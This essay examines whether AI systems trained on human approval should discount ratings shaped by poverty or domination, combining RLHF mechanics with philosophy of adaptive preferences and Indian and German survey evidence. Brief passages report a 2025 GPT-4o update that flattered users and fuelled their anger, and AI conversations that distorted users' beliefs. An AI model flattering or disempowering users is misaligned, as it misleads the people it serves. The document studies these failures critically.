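# Should AI trained on human approval discount approval formed under deprivation or domination?

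## Approval as a training target

Developers train many AI systems on human approval. People rate or compare a system's answers, and training makes the system more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly. Approval here means any favourable judgment of an output or action, such as a rating, a comparison, a thumbs-up or a statement of satisfaction. The method assumes that what people approve of is a good guide to what the system should do. Philosophers have long doubted that this holds for people who have come to expect little after living in poverty or under someone else's power.

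A domestic worker whose employer has withheld her wages for three months asks an AI system what to do, and it shows her two answers. One advises her to be patient, stay on good terms with the employer, spend less and hope that the money comes. The other sets out her options and the risks of each: a written demand, a complaint to the labour inspectorate, or a legal-aid office that takes such cases. She chooses the first answer. She may have good reason to, since she knows her employer and may expect to lose her job if she complains. She may also have stopped thinking of the wages as something she can claim, in which case philosophers would call her preference adaptive, meaning that the options available to her have shaped it. The training data records the same choice either way, and a system trained on it will tend to recommend patience to the next worker too.

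She is both deprived, meaning she lacks the means or opportunities for a basically decent life, and dominated, meaning others have the power to interfere with her at will, whether or not they use it. Whether a system trained on approval should give hers less weight for that reason depends partly on what effect her click has in training.

### From Arthur and Hugh to the reward model

In the 2010s, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents, the purest form of the idea. Christiano calls the agent Arthur and its human overseer Hugh. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating, between 0 and 1, that Hugh would give if he understood the situation and considered the action at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

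Arthur takes the actions Hugh would approve of and pursues no further outcome. In chess it plays the moves Hugh would think good, so Hugh's skill limits how well it plays. Christiano accepted that limit because mistakes in such a system should be mild. If Hugh were apathetic and rated carelessly, Arthur would do lackluster work, and Hugh would soon notice. A machine with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, may work against its owner and hide the fact.

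The reassurance is weaker if the worker takes Hugh's place. Arthur recommends patience, she is content with that, and nobody notices a mistake. Requiring her to consider the matter "at length" only partly helps. Christiano worried that very long reflection could change a person's priorities in strange ways, so he preferred to imagine a few hours of thought under normal conditions. A few hours might let the worker spot a bad argument, but she would spend them under her normal conditions, which include the employer.

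Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses data to approximate Arthur. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use preference data as a proxy because nobody can write down what people want from an answer as a formula to optimise. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) divides the procedure into four steps. Raters, who may be paid workers or ordinary users, rank alternative outputs. Developers combine the rankings where several raters judged the same output. They use the result to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will approve of any given output. Then they adjust the language model until it tends to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

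The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The function σ turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a worker prefers the first. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training infers the scores from workers' choices. If 73 of 100 workers prefer the patient answer, the reward model learns to score it about one point higher than the other answer.

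Only the difference between scores matters. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so a high score means that an answer beat its rivals, even if it was a bad answer. The formula also has no term for who chose or under what conditions. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on the same method, adds that a reward model reduces helpfulness, honesty and many other qualities to a single number.

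The formula assumes that people usually choose what is better for them and sometimes err at random. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that people's errors are systematic. Suppose that the patient answer does workers an amount of good u_A, that the other answer does u_B, and that long deprivation adds a fixed amount d to the appeal of the patient answer. The reward model will then learn r_A − r_B = u_A − u_B + d. More comparisons from the same people make the estimate of this total more precise, but they cannot separate d from u_A − u_B. To do that, a developer needs information from outside the ratings.

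Optimisation can then enlarge the lead. In a common version, developers maximise the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour, with λ setting the penalty's strength. The exact solution multiplies each answer's earlier probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its score, and rescales. If the two answers started out equally likely, a one-point lead with λ = 0.25 makes the patient answer about 55 times as likely as the other, so a 73% majority among the raters becomes 98% of the outputs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and traces it to bias in the raters' preferences, which even a reward model with unlimited data would reproduce. Real training is less exact, and the size of the effect may differ.

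### What human ratings still do

Developers no longer train models on human approval alone. When an answer can't be checked mechanically, they rely mainly on preference comparisons and rubrics, which are written criteria for grading an answer, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). A language model can also rank answers in place of people. In constitutional AI, it ranks them using a list of principles that people wrote. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) groups this method with others that make human supervision go further. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) could have based its reward model's weights on human preferences, but its experiments used AI feedback guided by a constitution.

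Anthropic's documents describe training that draws on both written values and human preferences. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, aims at the values in a written constitution. The card also mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection". The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, without giving its share, and says that a chat may be used in training if the user sends feedback with the thumbs buttons.

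OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training models with several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written Model Spec, and whether users like them. In April 2025, an update to the GPT-4o model added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days after its release began. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The few users who tried the update before launch had seemed to like it, so approval misled the company in testing as well as in training.

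Any developer that mixes signals therefore already decides how much approval counts. Discounting would go further by making the weight of a person's approval depend on that person's circumstances. Those circumstances still matter when a developer uses a constitution. Coyne observes that a language model applying a principle draws on its pretraining text for the meaning of the words and for intuitions about how to apply them. If that text presents late wages in domestic work as ordinary, the AI judge may treat them as ordinary too.

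### Whose approval, and what it is for

Several people may have a view of the advice the worker receives. A paid rater who has never met her compares the two answers. The worker, as the user, presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Her children, her colleagues and the employer are third parties who live with the consequences. If the employer asks the system for a letter that puts off the wages again, the employer becomes the user and the worker becomes a third party. The feedback data, meaning the ratings and comparisons the system learns from, then includes no rating from her, so there is no approval of hers to discount.

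A paid rater's approval may not express the rater's own view. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained on human approval, to their own preferences. According to Coyne, they screened applicants for the rating work partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with 75% agreement as a soft threshold. In a study from the same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A rater's own hardship could therefore affect the data more under Anthropic's instructions than under OpenAI's.

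Users speak for themselves, but what they like at the time may not be good for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might have disempowered the user, for example by distorting the user's beliefs. Users rated these conversations favourably. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The result therefore does not show that they liked the disempowering part.

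Approval can also serve as evidence or as an exercise of authority. In Coyne's terms, evidence gives other people a reason to believe something because of what a person says, while authority gives them a reason to act because of who the person is. The worker's preference for patience gives a developer evidence about what would be good for her, since she knows her employer, her savings and her tolerance for stress better than any rater does. Her approval can also be an exercise of authority, because whether to challenge her employer is her decision, and her answer settles it even if she has judged badly.

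Much of the dispute over discounting is about whether to treat approval as evidence of what is good for people or as a choice that counts in its own right. Someone who treats it as evidence has reason to correct for known distortions, just as they would add two kilos to the reading from bathroom scales known to read two kilos light. Someone who treats it as a choice has less reason to, since election officials don't correct a vote because the voter reasoned poorly.

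Coyne is mostly concerned with a group's authority over how a system behaves towards everyone. A representative panel might have that authority if the developers agreed to be bound by it, but rating responses does not by itself give it to a lone rater. The worker's authority over her own affairs has a different source and is narrower. It covers what she does about her wages, but not what the system tells the next worker. Training blurs this distinction because it turns one person's rating of advice about her own life into a general tendency in the system's advice. A developer who gives that rating less weight has not overruled her decision, but comes closer to doing so if the retrained system keeps urging her to take options she has already turned down.

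Many judgments contain both elements, and Coyne advises developers to split them into dimensions and use a suitable procedure for each. For example, the deadline for a wage complaint is a matter of fact, and a worker's approval of an answer is weak evidence that it is correct. But she should decide how much risk of dismissal to accept to recover the money.

### A standard other than satisfaction

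Anyone who calls approval misleading evidence of a person's good needs an idea of that good that does not rest on approval. In debates about poverty, the best-known candidate is the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began to develop in the 1980s and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum carried further. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) sets out the approach's central distinction, between functionings and capabilities. Functionings are the things a person actually does or is, such as taking part in a strike or being well nourished. Capabilities are the functionings a person is really able to choose. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the one who fasts could eat. What a person is really able to choose depends on "conversion factors", the personal, social and environmental conditions that let people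 use what they formally have. A legal right to wages gives a worker little if she cannot read the claim form, if custom forbids servants to complain, or if the office is a day's journey away.

Sen and Nussbaum distrust satisfaction as a measure of how well a life is going. It reflects a person's state of mind but not the options they had, so it doesn't distinguish a modest life that someone chose from one that circumstances forced on them. It also moves with expectations. A person who has long had little may be pleased with very small improvements, and her contentment then hides what she lacks. Nussbaum names ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and holds that a government must secure a threshold level of each for every citizen. A society that overrides them delivers, in her phrase, "a merely animal level of satisfaction".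 Ratti and Graves remark that it is unclear where the threshold lies. Sen refused to fix a list and left the choice and weighting of capabilities to public reasoning, which makes the approach hard to turn into a rule for sorting ratings.

### What discounting might mean

Discounting, strictly, means giving a piece of approval less weight than other approval, down to no weight at all. Proposals to correct for deprivation or domination also include milder steps that leave the weight alone, at least at first. A developer who doubts the worker's rating could do any of the following:

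- Exclude it, by deleting the rating or dropping the rater. This can change a dataset a good deal. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their ground was that such answers may not express preferences at all, which would not apply to a worker who steadily prefers patience.
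- Down-weight it, so that the rating stays in the data but counts for, say, half as much in the error that training tries to reduce.
- Flag it. The rating keeps its full weight and carries a note, and a person can review it or compare models trained with and without ratings of that sort.
- Ask again, with fuller information about her options or in a setting that the employer cannot observe.

A developer can exclude or down-weight the rating without the worker knowing. Asking her again lets her answer for herself, but it takes her time and requires the developer to keep a link between her and the rating, when she may have good reason to stay anonymous.

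## What adaptive preferences are, and what is mistaken for them

A developer who wants to exclude, down-weight, flag or re-collect certain ratings first has to identify them. The domestic worker's preference for patience may be adaptive, but it has other possible explanations. Philosophers have been trying to distinguish such possibilities since the early 1980s, and they still use "adaptive preference" to mean several different things.

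### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster coined the term "adaptive preferences". In *Sour grapes*, Elster (1982) starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. He used the fable against utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If someone keeps the grapes from the fox, a utilitarian counts no loss, because the fox doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he expected to go without, so his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

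On Elster's account, a preference is adaptive when a person's limited options have produced it through a process that works "behind my back", so that the person neither decides on the change nor notices it. Having many wants that they cannot satisfy puts people under a kind of strain that psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and the mind can ease it by downgrading whatever is out of reach. Elster adds that the process tends to overshoot and leave people meeker than their situation requires. If that has happened to the worker, she may have given up on wages that the labour inspectorate could have recovered.

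Her employer need not have planned any of this. The political theorist Steven Lukes had argued that the supreme exercise of power is to make other people want what you want them to want. Elster doubted that rulers can do this on purpose. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he thought the subjects become content because it makes their own lives bearable.

### A lifetime of getting used to it

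Many deprived people never wanted what they lack, unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave them up. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, and had no idea that it violated her rights. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Another woman, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work, and she didn't protest because that was how things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but hadn't thought of themselves as malnourished until a government programme raised the subject. They then began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor.

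The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* calls this pattern "life-long habituation" and distinguishes it from Elster's account, in which adaptive preferences form through a blind psychic process. Nussbaum takes the idea from Amartya Sen, whose central case is a woman who doesn't desire some basic good because she has always lacked it or because people have told her it is not for women like her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of someone who is very ill but says and believes their health is fine.

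Nussbaum points out that Sen's cases are broader than Elster's in including people who never gave anything up, but narrower in that they all concern basic goods such as health and nutrition. She thinks this restriction is needed. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, and most short people stop hoping to play professional basketball. Elster's account seems to imply that these changes are bad, as Jayamma's resignation is, although most people are better off for having made them.

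Some of Sen's best-known examples don't fit Elster's definition. Sen writes of beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives who take pleasure in small mercies and suppress intense suffering because they have to go on living. Someone who suppresses her suffering knows that it is there. She has changed how much she lets herself feel or complain, but no unconscious process has changed her preferences, and she may still rank a life without the suffering far above the one she has. If she gives an answer a thumbs-up because it got her through the day, her satisfaction is real and not feigned out of fear, but it is weak evidence of what she wants.

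Satisfaction and preference can also diverge in less extreme situations. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, cites research on people who wear a colostomy bag because surgery has rerouted their bowel. Those with a permanent bag report higher well-being than those with a temporary one, so their contentment has evidently adapted, but they would still prefer to live without the bag.

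People may also adapt in some areas of life and not in others. Jayamma accepted unequal pay but fiercely defended her bodily integrity. Vasanti put up with violence for years but wanted more control over her economic well-being throughout. According to Ann Cudd's review of Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader, a philosopher, thinks it is typical for people with adaptive preferences to fail to want what is good for them only selectively. A developer who discounted everything Jayamma approved of would lose her judgments about violence, which nobody has reason to doubt, along with her judgments about pay.

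### The same options, ranked differently

David Enoch, a philosopher of law and ethics, thinks that much of the literature describes adaptive preferences carelessly. One of his examples is a teenager who wants above all to compose great music. She would put philosophy second and law third. It becomes clear that she lacks the talent to compose, though she could be a decent philosopher, and she chooses philosophy. People readily call her preference for philosophy adaptive, but Enoch asks what she prefers it to. Writing a ≻ b for "she prefers a to b", her original ranking is

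composing ≻ philosophy ≻ law

If she keeps this ranking and takes the best career still open to her, nothing about her preferences has changed. She preferred philosophy to law before and she still does. Her preference has adapted only if she has come to hold

philosophy ≻ composing

so that she would now choose philosophy even if she could become a great composer. Either way she enrols on the same course, and an observer sees the same choice.

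Enoch therefore defines a preference as adaptive if information about what is feasible has shaped or revised how the person ranks the same options, but not because feasibility changed how desirable those options are. The last condition rules out changes due to the burden or risk of getting an option. Suppose the fox could reach the grapes by a dangerous climb. He may sensibly leave them alone while still believing they are sweet, and he would take them if someone handed them to him. Enoch concedes that, once such changes are excluded, clear cases are harder to find than philosophers had assumed.

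Richard Pettigrew's *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024) describes a lesbian woman in Britain in 2012 who comes to prefer staying unmarried because she cannot marry the person she loves. Same-sex couples there could not marry until 2014. Her preference is adaptive if she ranks staying unmarried above marriage itself, and would do so even if the law let her marry. Pettigrew contrasts her with a gay man in a strict religious community who chooses a relationship with a woman because a relationship with a man would mean expulsion. If he is only choosing a woman and the community over a man and no community, his preference has not adapted. It adapts if he comes to prefer the relationship with the woman whether or not the community would expel him for being with a man.

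The most disputed example is a woman in a very conservative society who eats too little to stay healthy so that her husband and sons can have more than they need. Her society punishes women who refuse. If she eats little to avoid punishment, her preference isn't adaptive on Enoch's definition, because she is responding to a penalty. Pettigrew describes a woman who has come to value the sacrifice and will defend it. Her preference is adaptive in Enoch's sense only if she would still rather give her husband extra food than eat enough herself when she could eat enough without penalty. Enoch admits that this may not be the most natural way to understand her.

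Vasanti is a doubtful case for a different reason. She preferred staying in a violent marriage to leaving, which was hard for a woman who depended on her husband, but she never preferred a violent marriage to a peaceful one. The adaptation was in her idea of what she was entitled to, which Enoch's definition covers only if it extends beyond preferences. He intends it to, since he also applies the term to choices, consent and commitments to principles.

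Enoch argues that an adapted ranking is suspect because the person changed it for the wrong kind of reason. Ordinarily someone loses interest in composing because of something about composing, such as the pay. The teenager loses interest because continuing to want it hurts. Enoch compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because someone has offered money for the belief. The money may make the belief worth having, but it isn't evidence about how many stars there are. Similarly, her new ranking is no evidence that composing is worse than she used to think. The change may still be good for her, and Enoch is confident that for some people living under oppression such a change is an important means of survival. A system that learned from her ratings could therefore misjudge the value of composing and still give her the advice that suits her best.

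### Ratings that only look adaptive

Khader's book is about public institutions that try to improve the lives of poor and oppressed women, and she warns them against seeing adaptive preferences where there are none. Cudd's review describes three mistakes, all of which a developer could also make when interpreting ratings.

Khader calls the first "psychologizing the structural", in which an observer takes a choice among bad options to show what the person wants overall. If a system shows the teenager two pieces of career advice, one recommending philosophy and the other law, and she prefers the first, her choice doesn't show whether she wants to compose, because neither answer mentioned it. The domestic worker would presumably like an employer who pays on time, but no answer could offer her that. Cudd observes that people's choices reveal only how they rank the options they have. Enoch warns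 that taking away someone's best available option, without changing the conditions that made it the best, adds insult to injury. A developer would risk doing this by training a system to stop suggesting patience to workers who cannot safely complain.

An imposed trade-off, in which unjust conditions force someone to give up one basic good to keep another, is also easily mistaken for an adaptive preference. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection by having unprotected sex with her husband because angering him could leave her without income or physical safety. If an AI system advises her to insist on condoms and she presses thumbs-down, her reason may be that following the advice would get her beaten, so we can't infer from her rating that she is indifferent to HIV. Khader thinks observers make this mistake when they treat a good life as a single quantity instead of several separate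 goods. Cudd finds the example odd and sees a simpler choice in it, between dying later of HIV and dying sooner of starvation or assault. On both readings, the problem is the woman's situation, since her priorities are sound.

*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a still harsher case, in which a mother marries off her ten-year-old daughter because she cannot feed her. The mother knows the harm that child marriage does and doesn't think the marriage is good. She might well dislike an answer that explained those harms and prefer one about finding a financially stable husband for her daughter. The daughter, who has the most to lose, rates neither answer. A reward model could learn from the mother's ratings that parents in her position don't value warnings about child marriage, even though her preference came from a lack of food.

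The remaining mistake is to confuse difference with deprivation, when people can live well in unfamiliar ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Uma Narayan's account of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. These women readily acknowledge that seclusion limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men. They also value the modesty it signifies and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. If one of them prefers advice on earning money from home to advice on finding an office job, she may simply be living by her values, though a developer might put the preference down to adaptation. She has still lost schooling, as she says herself, so people whose way of life is unfamiliar can also be deprived.

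False beliefs produce another group of misleading ratings. The worker may choose the patient answer because she thinks the labour inspectorate doesn't deal with domestic service. If she is wrong, her ranking of the outcomes may still be ordinary, and correct information about the inspectorate could change her choice. Enoch's example is a low-paid Walmart employee who votes on the assumption that America offers him unlimited opportunity, although nobody in his family has been to college.

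Beliefs can also adapt, however, and Elster and Enoch classify the resulting preferences differently. Elster separates adaptive preferences from wishful thinking, which changes how a person sees the situation but not how they evaluate it. By that standard, the fox in the French version of the fable, who thinks the grapes are green, is a wishful thinker. Enoch still counts this preference as adaptive, because the fox formed the false belief without evidence, in response to finding the grapes out of reach. Suppose the worker has persuaded herself that money won from an employer brings bad luck. If she holds this false belief because it makes the loss easier to bear, a leaflet on labour law may not change her mind.

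Learning also changes what people approve of. A worker who took a complaint to the inspectorate, waited a year and recovered nothing may prefer patience because she has tried complaining. Elster argues that people who know both sides of a question should count for more than people who know only one. By that standard, a rule that discounted the worker's approval because she is poor would discount one of the best-informed ratings in the data.

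Elster suggests distinguishing learning from adaptation by checking whether the change in preference reverses. His example is a farm labourer who is reluctant to leave the countryside, moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If moving him back would restore his old preference, he had adapted to wherever he was living. If he would still prefer the city, he has probably learned something about it. One could apply the same test to Pettigrew's woman. If she wanted to marry as soon as the law allowed it, her earlier preference had probably adapted to the ban. If she still preferred to stay unmarried, she might have found good reasons against marriage in the meantime. The test is fallible because, as Elster notes, addiction can also be irreversible. It also needs two ratings from the same person in different circumstances, which a dataset of single comparisons doesn't contain.

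Finally, people sometimes change their wants on purpose. Elster calls this character planning and associates it with Stoic and Buddhist philosophy. In his example, someone who fails to get a promotion may rationalise by deciding that their superiors fear their ability, adapt by deciding that the top job isn't worth having, or practise character planning by rearranging their life to enjoy the leisure that a lesser job allows. In each case, the person might give a high rating to an answer that advised them to stay where they are. Elster finds that planners usually raise their opinion of what they have, while adapters lower their opinion of what they lack, but he concedes that in general only the history of the want can show which has happened. Enoch gives the distinction less weight. He counts the teenager's preference as adaptive whether or not she talked herself into it consciously.

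Someone can also close off an option because of a preference they already have. A person who blocks gambling sites on their phone, and then likes advice about evenings without gambling, has preferences that match their limited options, but the preferences came first. Elster calls this precommitment and sees nothing troubling in the match.

### Beliefs, choices, desires and values

The term "adaptive preferences" covers so many different states that it may be better to drop it. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) proposes replacing "preferences" with "beliefs", "choices", "desires" and "values". Similarly, Cudd asks Khader why we should say that a woman who chooses rationally under bad conditions has an adaptive preference, when nothing is wrong with her preference and the problem is the choice she had to make.

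A rating is always a choice in one thin sense, since the rater picks an answer or presses a button. But it is a choice between texts. The domestic worker commits herself to nothing by picking the patient answer, and she could file a complaint the next morning. To learn anything about her from the click, one has to know what lay behind it, and it could have been any of the four:

- She believes that the inspectorate turns domestic workers away.
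- She has chosen to wait, because a complaint might cost her the job, though she would complain if it were safe.
- She no longer desires the money enough to pursue it, and would let the matter drop even if complaining carried no risk.
- She values loyalty, and thinks that someone who lives in a family's house should not take the family to court.

Each of these explanations calls for a different response. If she is mistaken, she needs information, and if her choice was constrained, she needs a safer way to complain. Only the lost desire is a plausible adaptive preference in Enoch's narrow sense, and that depends partly on whether she lost it because the money seemed out of reach. Loyalty might be an adapted value or one she would hold in any circumstances. We can't tell which explanation is right from the click alone, but a written comment would help, and so would asking her what she would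 do if her job were safe. Enoch doubts, though, that outsiders can often find out which description fits a person, and he warns that the inquiry needed might be morally unacceptable. An interview thorough enough to find out why a woman stopped wanting her wages would be very intrusive, especially if her employer might hear of it.

*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* expresses the most concern about values, because people's sense of meaning and identity depends on them. Trying to change an adapted value will probably cause inner conflict and distress and leave the person less able to act. Some values are also sacred, meaning that a community treats them as infinitely important, and even deliberating about such a value violates it. Pairwise comparison handles these values badly, because a single scale of scores implies that enough of one good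 can always outweigh another. If the worker regards loyalty to the household as sacred, she may be offended to be asked whether three months' wages would outweigh it. If the interface requires her to pick an answer anyway, her click will enter the reward model as a measure of how much her loyalty is worth.

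## Evidence that deprivation changes what people report

The stories of Vasanti and Jayamma are good evidence that some people adapt to deprivation, but they don't show how many people do or how much it changes what those people say. A developer needs to know both before discounting anyone's approval, because correcting for an effect that is rare or goes in the opposite direction would make the data worse. The best evidence comes from surveys of health, life satisfaction and attitudes to domestic violence, and it is more mixed than the philosophy suggests.

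### Reported illness in India

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, near Calcutta. In the published report, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949), 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in "indifferent" health. Sen made this result famous in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Widows in rural India have often had little property or support, so he doubted that they were so much healthier than the widowers.

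Nearly all of the gap is in the "indifferent" category. Sen reports that 45.6% of widowers and no widows described their health this way. By subtraction, about 2.9% of widowers and 2.5% of widows called themselves ill. The word "indifferent" prompts people to compare their health with the health they think they ought to have, and a widow who expects little may find nothing to complain of, which fits Sen's reading well. But a figure of exactly zero is odd, and it could also have come from the way the interviews were done, for instance if relatives answered for the widows or if the widows thought it improper to complain to an official. We can't tell from the answers alone how healthy either group was.

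Sen was wary of another survey from the same famine for a similar reason. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he describes a researcher who asked people receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died, and who concluded that the famine had killed more men than women. Relief officials were more reluctant to feed able-bodied men, so more of the people questioned were women. Women usually have more male than female relatives in their immediate families, because they have husbands, so they were bound to report more dead men. Fuller records showed about the same balance of male and female deaths as in ordinary years.

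Sen's other main evidence, from the British Medical Journal editorial *Health: perception versus observation* (Sen, 2002), compares reported illness with life expectancy across whole states. People in Kerala lived to about 74, longer than anywhere else in India, and almost all its young people could read. Yet they reported far more illness than people in any other state, even when Sen compared people of the same age. People in Bihar, where medical care and schooling were very poor, reported the least. Americans reported more of the same illnesses than Keralans did. Relying on these reports alone would make Bihar seem the healthiest of the three places and the United States the least healthy.

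The comparison is rough because its Indian illness figures come from the mid-1970s, the American ones from the mid-1980s and the life expectancies from the mid-1990s. But the pattern within India has lasted. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, followed the national surveys from 1953–54 to 2014 and found that reported illness stayed well above the national average in Kerala and far below it in Bihar. Officials changed the definition of illness during that period. Early rounds counted people as ill if they had spent at least 24 hours in bed or could not carry on their normal activities. Later rounds counted any departure from physical or mental well-being, which depends much more on a person's own standard of what is normal.

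Comparing states can't show which people within a state under-report illness, and studies of individuals provide some evidence against Sen's reading. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an analysis by S. V. Subramanian and colleagues (2009) of three national surveys from 1995 to 2004. People without schooling reported more illness, although they should report less if deprived Indians fail to notice it. Their odds of reporting any illness were 49% higher than those of educated people, and they were about two and a half times as likely as people with post-secondary education to say they had been sick in the past fifteen days. In the 2014 survey, Srinivasan and colleagues also found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness.

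Other studies point the opposite way. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that in Indian health surveys wealthier people tend to report more illness than poorer people, although the poor die younger. In a study by Dilip that Srinivasan and colleagues review, people in Kerala's highest spending group in 1995–96 were 41% more likely to report an illness than those in the lowest. Dilip suspected that part of this gap was artificial, because people who can reach and afford a doctor learn about more of their illnesses. The two sets of results need not contradict each other, since schooling and spending are different measures of advantage and the surveys asked different questions. Together, they show that the poor do not always report less illness.

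Whether poor people report more or less illness than rich people doesn't settle whether they under-report it. Suppose that 40 of 100 poor people are ill and half of them say so, while 15 of 100 rich people are ill and all of them say so. Surveyors will record more illness among the poor, 20 cases compared with 15, even though half of the poor people who are ill didn't report it. Subramanian's result shows that any under-reporting was too small to hide the extra illness among people without schooling, but it doesn't show that there was no under-reporting.

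Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared what people said about hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests on the same people. The self-reports substantially understated both diseases. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of states because it checks people's reports against their own test results. But high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, and earlier studies, mostly in rich countries, also found significant gaps, so people can be unaware of it without being deprived. Onur and Velamuri also note that people's ratings of their overall health predict mortality fairly well. Someone who doesn't know they have hypertension may therefore still be right that they are in poor health.

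Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, compared how older people with similar conditions rated their own health, using a 1995–96 survey that also recorded more objective signs of illness and disability. Region generally had a significant effect on how women perceived their health, which supports Sen's view that where people live affects their reports. A correction for deprivation based on income alone could miss this effect, since two equally poor women in different regions might describe the same health differently.

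Sen explains the state figures mainly by differences in knowledge. People with schooling and clinics nearby can more easily recognise a treatable condition, which people without them may take for a natural state of being. In *Objectivity and Position* (1992), Sen calls an observation positionally objective if others in the same position would make it too, as when people on earth see the moon as small. A villager who has never met a healthy person of her age may similarly report what anyone in her place would see. On Enoch's definition, her preferences haven't adapted if she would want treatment as soon as she learned that it existed. The health surveys are therefore much better evidence that deprived people lack information than that they have stopped wanting to be well.

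### Satisfaction after years of poverty

If people adapted to poverty as the fox did to the grapes it couldn't reach, their satisfaction should fall when they become poor and recover as they stop wanting what they can't afford. Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi tested this in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), using data from 1985 to 2012 on almost 54,000 people in a German survey that interviews the same people every year. This let them compare a person's life satisfaction in poor years with the same person's satisfaction in other years, which removes differences between naturally cheerful and gloomy people.

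Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, fell further the deeper their poverty was, and did not recover while they remained poor. The researchers wrote that poverty "starts bad and stays bad". They also checked whether the way people became poor explained this lack of adaptation, and found no cause that did. These findings seriously challenge the expectation that poor people will become content within a few years.

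Tania Burchardt (2005), in *Are One Man's Rags Another Man's Riches?*, had reached a compatible result for income in Britain. She used ten years of the British Household Panel Survey to test whether people's satisfaction with a given income depends on their previous income. Over the longer run, people seemed to get used to a rise in income but not to a fall. So a rich person's approval may also have adapted, because comforts that once pleased them no longer do. If approval-trained AI should correct for adaptation itself, it would have to correct for this too.

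Both studies bear more on Elster's account than on Nussbaum's. Someone who becomes poor at forty can measure the loss against a better-off past, which Jayamma didn't have. A method that compares people with their own past can't detect an adaptation that was complete before the first interview. Poverty in Germany is also milder than severe malnutrition in Andhra Pradesh. Studies of this kind count people as poor if their household income is well below the national median, and in Germany most such people have clean water, schools and a doctor. The panel evidence shows that people who fall into poverty in a rich country don't come to like it, but it doesn't show whether people who have always been very poor would describe their lives as satisfactory.

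Persistently low satisfaction is evidence against contentment, but not against resignation. A person can be miserable about being poor for ten years and still have stopped believing that complaining would help. This matters for feedback data because the domestic worker might rate her life three out of ten and still prefer the answer that counsels patience.

### What women say about work and violence

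Adaptation may also affect whether people think they have interests of their own. Sen notes in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that observers have often thought a typical rural Indian woman would find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or answer it by describing her family's. Some writers concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such societies. Sen replied that women's perceptions varied a good deal even there and could change sharply with politics or paid work. He also thought that when women don't separate their own welfare from their family's, an unequal division of food and medical care is more likely to last, because the person who gets less doesn't object.

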